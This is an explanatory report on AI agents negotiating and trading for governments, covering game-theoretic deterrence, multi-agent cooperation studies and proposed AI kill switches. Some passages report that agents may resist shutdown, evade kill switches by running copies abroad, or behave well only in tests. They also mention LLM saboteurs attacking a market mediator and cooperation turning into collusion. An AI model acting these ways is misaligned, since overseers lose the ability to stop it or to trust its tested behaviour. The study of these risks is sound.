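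But the 69-day limit leaves time to check whether an alarm is real. If a monitor raises an alarm on day 10 and officials investigate for two weeks, retaliation on day 24 still deters an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. If the investigation reduces false alarms to 0.1% a day, the agreement is worth 2.8 a day instead of 2. Governments could therefore automate the monitoring and have people approve only acts of retaliation. That would be much less work than having a human approve everything AI agents do, which Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) is probably unrealistic.

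### Four ways to get selfish agents to cooperate

Some arrangements rely less on the threat of retaliation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them across four games, with each model instructed to maximise its own points. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the currency example, and another was a three-player public-goods game. In the third, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named the higher price then pays $2 to the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

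The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all except GPT-4o almost always chose the selfish action. Two of these five did not use extended reasoning, so the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in reasoning models is no longer confined to such models.

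In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results when simulated users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | How it works | All six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game, no agreement | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
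| Reputation | New partner each round, whose own record is visible | 32% | – |
| Fuller reputation | Also shows the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | A neutral program acts for players who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

A contract works by changing the payoffs. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from defecting too.

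A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. It might promise to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and to defect on behalf of the one who delegates if the other refuses. The player who refuses then gets at most 1, whereas each would get 2 if both delegated.

Contracts outperformed mediation largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. The gap almost disappeared once users switched to better models.

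The weak result for reputation is discouraging for large groups of countries. Many models free-rode in the first round, before anyone had a record. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. As in the earlier public-goods game, each player would rather leave punishment to others. But governments deal with the same partners year after year, which makes their situation closer to repetition.

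Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can sustain cooperation among perfectly rational players. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of future rounds. But universal defection is also stable under every mechanism, so adopting one doesn't guarantee cooperation. They also warn that cooperation among some agents can become collusion against everyone else.

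### Stopping a rush for the exit

In those games the payoffs stay fixed, but a financial institution can weaken as people leave it. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies this with a simulation called FRAIL, in which fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank pays them from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It survives if everyone stays, but each withdrawal makes staying riskier for the rest. Central banks faced a similar choice in 1931, when they rushed to move their reserves out of the pound.

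In a second setting, eight creditors have lent to a borrower whose assets will pay off later. Their loans come due in four waves, and each creditor can demand repayment or extend the loan. In a third, a crowdfunding project goes ahead only if enough backers pledge.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models, five times each in every setting. Without any mechanism, 77% of bank-run trials and 83% of debt-rollover trials failed, though no agent was told to cause trouble. Only 23% of crowdfunding trials failed, since a backer who hesitates doesn't damage the project for others.

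They then tried three kinds of commitment:

- **Paid commitments**: the bank or borrower pays agents that promise to stay, but only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements**: it asks them to stay without payment, and they can leave after giving one round's notice.
- **Coalitions**: the depositors or creditors organise themselves, see one another's positions, and must give notice before leaving.

Coalitions cut the failure rate in bank runs from 77% to 26%. In debt rollover, unpaid agreements did best, bringing the total payoff 63% of the way from the worst possible to the best, compared with 56% for coalitions. Successful trials had early commitment in common. About 60% of agents joined early under coalitions and 57% under unpaid agreements, but only 30% accepted paid commitments early. A treaty that lets members leave after giving notice might likewise get more of them to join early enough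 than a stricter one would.

The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the commitments themselves, because the mechanisms also gave agents information. Agents without a mechanism could not communicate and saw only the state of the bank or borrower, one round late. In each run, the same model played every role, which may have made agreement easier.

Shared institutions also have to withstand hostile members. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested this in a market of 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each of which produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the other side's goods and not deliver its own. Ng and Shen compared communication alone with seven additions, including contracts, reputation scores, fines and a court, and introduced up to 16 agents programmed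 to cheat. Mediation did best, so they attacked it with language-model saboteurs whose instructions they improved over six versions. The most damaging version cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse.

In all three studies, software carried out the agreements, as it did the laws that agents wrote in the fishing simulation. This removes the hardest part of the problem for states, which is getting governments to keep their commitments. FRAIL's depositors could not withdraw money they had committed or lie in their disclosures. No authority can bind a government in this way. A government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing it, and one that regrets a treaty can usually leave.

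### The safeguards that exist

Existing safeguards were mostly designed for people, and they differ in what they can detect and who stands behind them.

| Arrangement | What it detects | Who enforces it | How a state's agent could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF surveillance | Currency policies that harm other members | The IMF's board, mostly through criticism | Find a domestic reason for each intervention, or trade through state-owned banks |
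| Central-bank swap lines | Shortages of a foreign currency | The lending central bank, under a contract | As lender, demand favours; as borrower, take more risk because help is likely |
| Trading halts | Large, fast price changes | The exchange | Sell just before the halt, or trade elsewhere |
| AI kill switches (proposed) | Dangerous behaviour by AI agents | Undecided | Run copies in other countries, or behave well only in tests |

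Article IV of the IMF's founding agreement forbids members to manipulate exchange rates to gain an unfair competitive advantage. IMF economists usually visit each country once a year, question officials, and report to the board. A year is far longer than the 69 days in the example, although other governments may notice a large intervention sooner in published reserve figures.

Proving currency manipulation is probably a bigger problem than slow detection. The IMF has to show that a country intended to gain exports, and it gives the country's explanation the benefit of any reasonable doubt. It has never formally found a member guilty of manipulation. Its main practical penalty is to refuse loans, which means little to a country that doesn't need any. Expelling a member takes 85% of the votes, and the United States alone has enough votes to block it. An agent's instructions and records could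 provide the evidence the IMF now lacks, if the government agreed to hand them over.

Swap lines support a shared good directly. In a dollar swap, the Federal Reserve lends dollars to a foreign central bank and holds that bank's currency until the loan ends. They then reverse the exchange at the original rate, so the Federal Reserve loses nothing if the foreign currency falls, as long as the borrower repays. Foreign central banks had borrowed more than $580 billion this way by December 2008. The Federal Reserve has standing lines only with the central banks of Canada, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and Britain. Other countries depend on its willingness to help in a crisis, which is the weakness Kindleberger identified. An agent that served only the United States would lend if a foreign panic threatened American banks, but it might treat a panic that stayed abroad as a chance to bargain.

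Trading halts need no judgment about motives. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before late afternoon, and close for the day if it falls by 20%. Such rules can backfire if traders anticipate a halt. In January 2016 China began closing its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Markets closed early twice in four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the halt, and the regulator suspended the rule. AI agents could predict a halt more precisely than those investors did. The currency market has no central exchange that could stop all trading, and the halt in sterling futures during the pound's 2016 crash probably made the crash worse.

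### Who would press a kill switch?

Officials at the Bank of England have begun to consider safeguards for AI. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as an idea to explore in simulations, not as a plan. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) contains an earlier request for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

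The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that "a sensible starting point is rigorous model testing", to make sure that people can intervene and that their intervention works. He wanted models tested before and after they go into use, and thought formal regulation might come later, according to *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026). Central Banking ran the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), but in the passages Ingham quotes, Bailey asks more generally for evidence that a model can be stopped.

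A reliable way to shut these agents down may be hard to establish. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, points out that agents may resist being shut down, and that those running on cloud computers in several countries often have no single off-switch. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) says that lawmakers who want kill switches have also left unclear who would use one, what it would turn off and when.

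These questions are even harder when the agent serves a state. Its own government can stop it but may not want to while the agent is succeeding. A foreign government could close the accounts the agent trades through, but that would amount to a financial sanction, and countries would move their money to avoid it. If the agent was the main buyer of a falling currency, stopping it could also cause the panic that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

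A switch that stopped every country's agents at once would be fairer, but governments would have to agree on who controlled it. The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey also chairs, coordinates financial regulators but can't compel them. He told G20 finance ministers in August that risks from the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

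### Could AI make agreements cheaper?

The hopeful view is that AI agents would let governments settle many conflicts that are now too expensive to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain their way out of harmful spillovers if bargaining costs little. Suppose a subsidy would earn country A $10 million and cost country B $16 million. B could pay A $13 million to drop it, and both would be $3 million better off. That combined gain of $6 million wouldn't cover negotiations that cost $8 million, but it would if AI agents cut the cost to $2 million. The WTO's 166 members form 13,695 pairs, so there could be many such deals that no official has had time to pursue.

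*CoopEval* offers some support. In most of its games, at least one proposed contract or mediator won approval from every player 70 to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. But the players all knew exactly what each outcome was worth to everyone. Governments don't know this, and each has reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it. Faster agents would not remove this obstacle. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, generally no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money.

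Paying countries to avoid harm can also encourage threats. If B pays A to drop a subsidy, A's agent has a reason to draft others that A would not otherwise have introduced. A bargain between two countries may also hurt a third, as the supply deals in *TradeWar* could.

The argument that AI makes verification cheaper is stronger, because AI can compare far more shipping records, customs data and market prices than inspectors can. But the same technology would help a government hide an intervention among thousands of small trades. Deterrence depends on whether k falls overall, which no study has measured.

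Governments could also inspect one another's agents. To check that a rival still uses the approved software, they could compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the running program with that of the copy they inspected. Even if the two match, the rival could be running a second agent in secret, or its officials could be ignoring the approved agent's advice. The inspection might also mislead, because some models behave differently in tests than in real use, according to evidence Breeden cites.

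Some deals need less verification because little is at stake at any one time, as with the gold sales under the Tripartite Agreement. Agents could divide a large bargain into many small exchanges, such as matching tariff cuts of half a percentage point each week. A country that stopped halfway would gain at most one week's concession. This approach works better for tariffs than for emergency credit, which a country needs all at once during a financial panic.

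### Should an agent count other countries' losses?

A government could instead change its agent's objectives. Breeden suggested exploring whether trading agents' objectives could include public policy aims. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can fully close the gap between selfish behaviour and the best shared outcome, but agents that give weight to the group's welfare can close it.

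In the currency example, let w be the weight an agent gives to the other country's payoff. Complying is now worth 3 + 3w a day. Hidden cheating is still worth 5, because the victim gets 0, and mutual cheating is worth 1 + w. The agent complies if

δᵏ ≥ (2 − 3w) ÷ (4 − w)

| Weight on the other country | Cheating pays if hidden for (δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 days |
| 0.1 | 83 days |
| 0.25 | 110 days |
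| 0.5 | 194 days |
| Two thirds or more | Never |

A small weight on other countries' welfare does little if only one country adopts it. In the earlier devaluation example, a weight of 0.1 roughly halved each country's loss of 4, but only because all four countries adopted it. If only one does, the selfish three depreciate more until total depreciation is back at 4. If they share that increase equally, the considerate country loses 6.7 and the others lose 3.1 each. The shared damage doesn't fall, and the considerate country loses more than the 4 it would have lost by being selfish.

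A government therefore has good reason to refuse to act alone. Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, and the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. That dispute was about AI in general, but a finance minister could make the same argument against a trade agent that gives weight to other countries' interests. The minister would also have to explain to voters why the agent had turned down a policy that would have protected their jobs. Governments might accept a weight that applies only while other countries' agents use one too, but each government would then have to verify the objectives of the others' agents.

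Lengthening an agent's time horizon may be easier, because a country wouldn't have to give up anything for foreigners' sake. Raising the daily discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the limit on hidden cheating from 69 days to 693, far more than valuing a foreigner half as much as a citizen would. A minister who wants results before an election might resist a longer horizon too. Many countries already let officials who don't face elections set interest rates, and they could let similar officials set their agents' time horizons.
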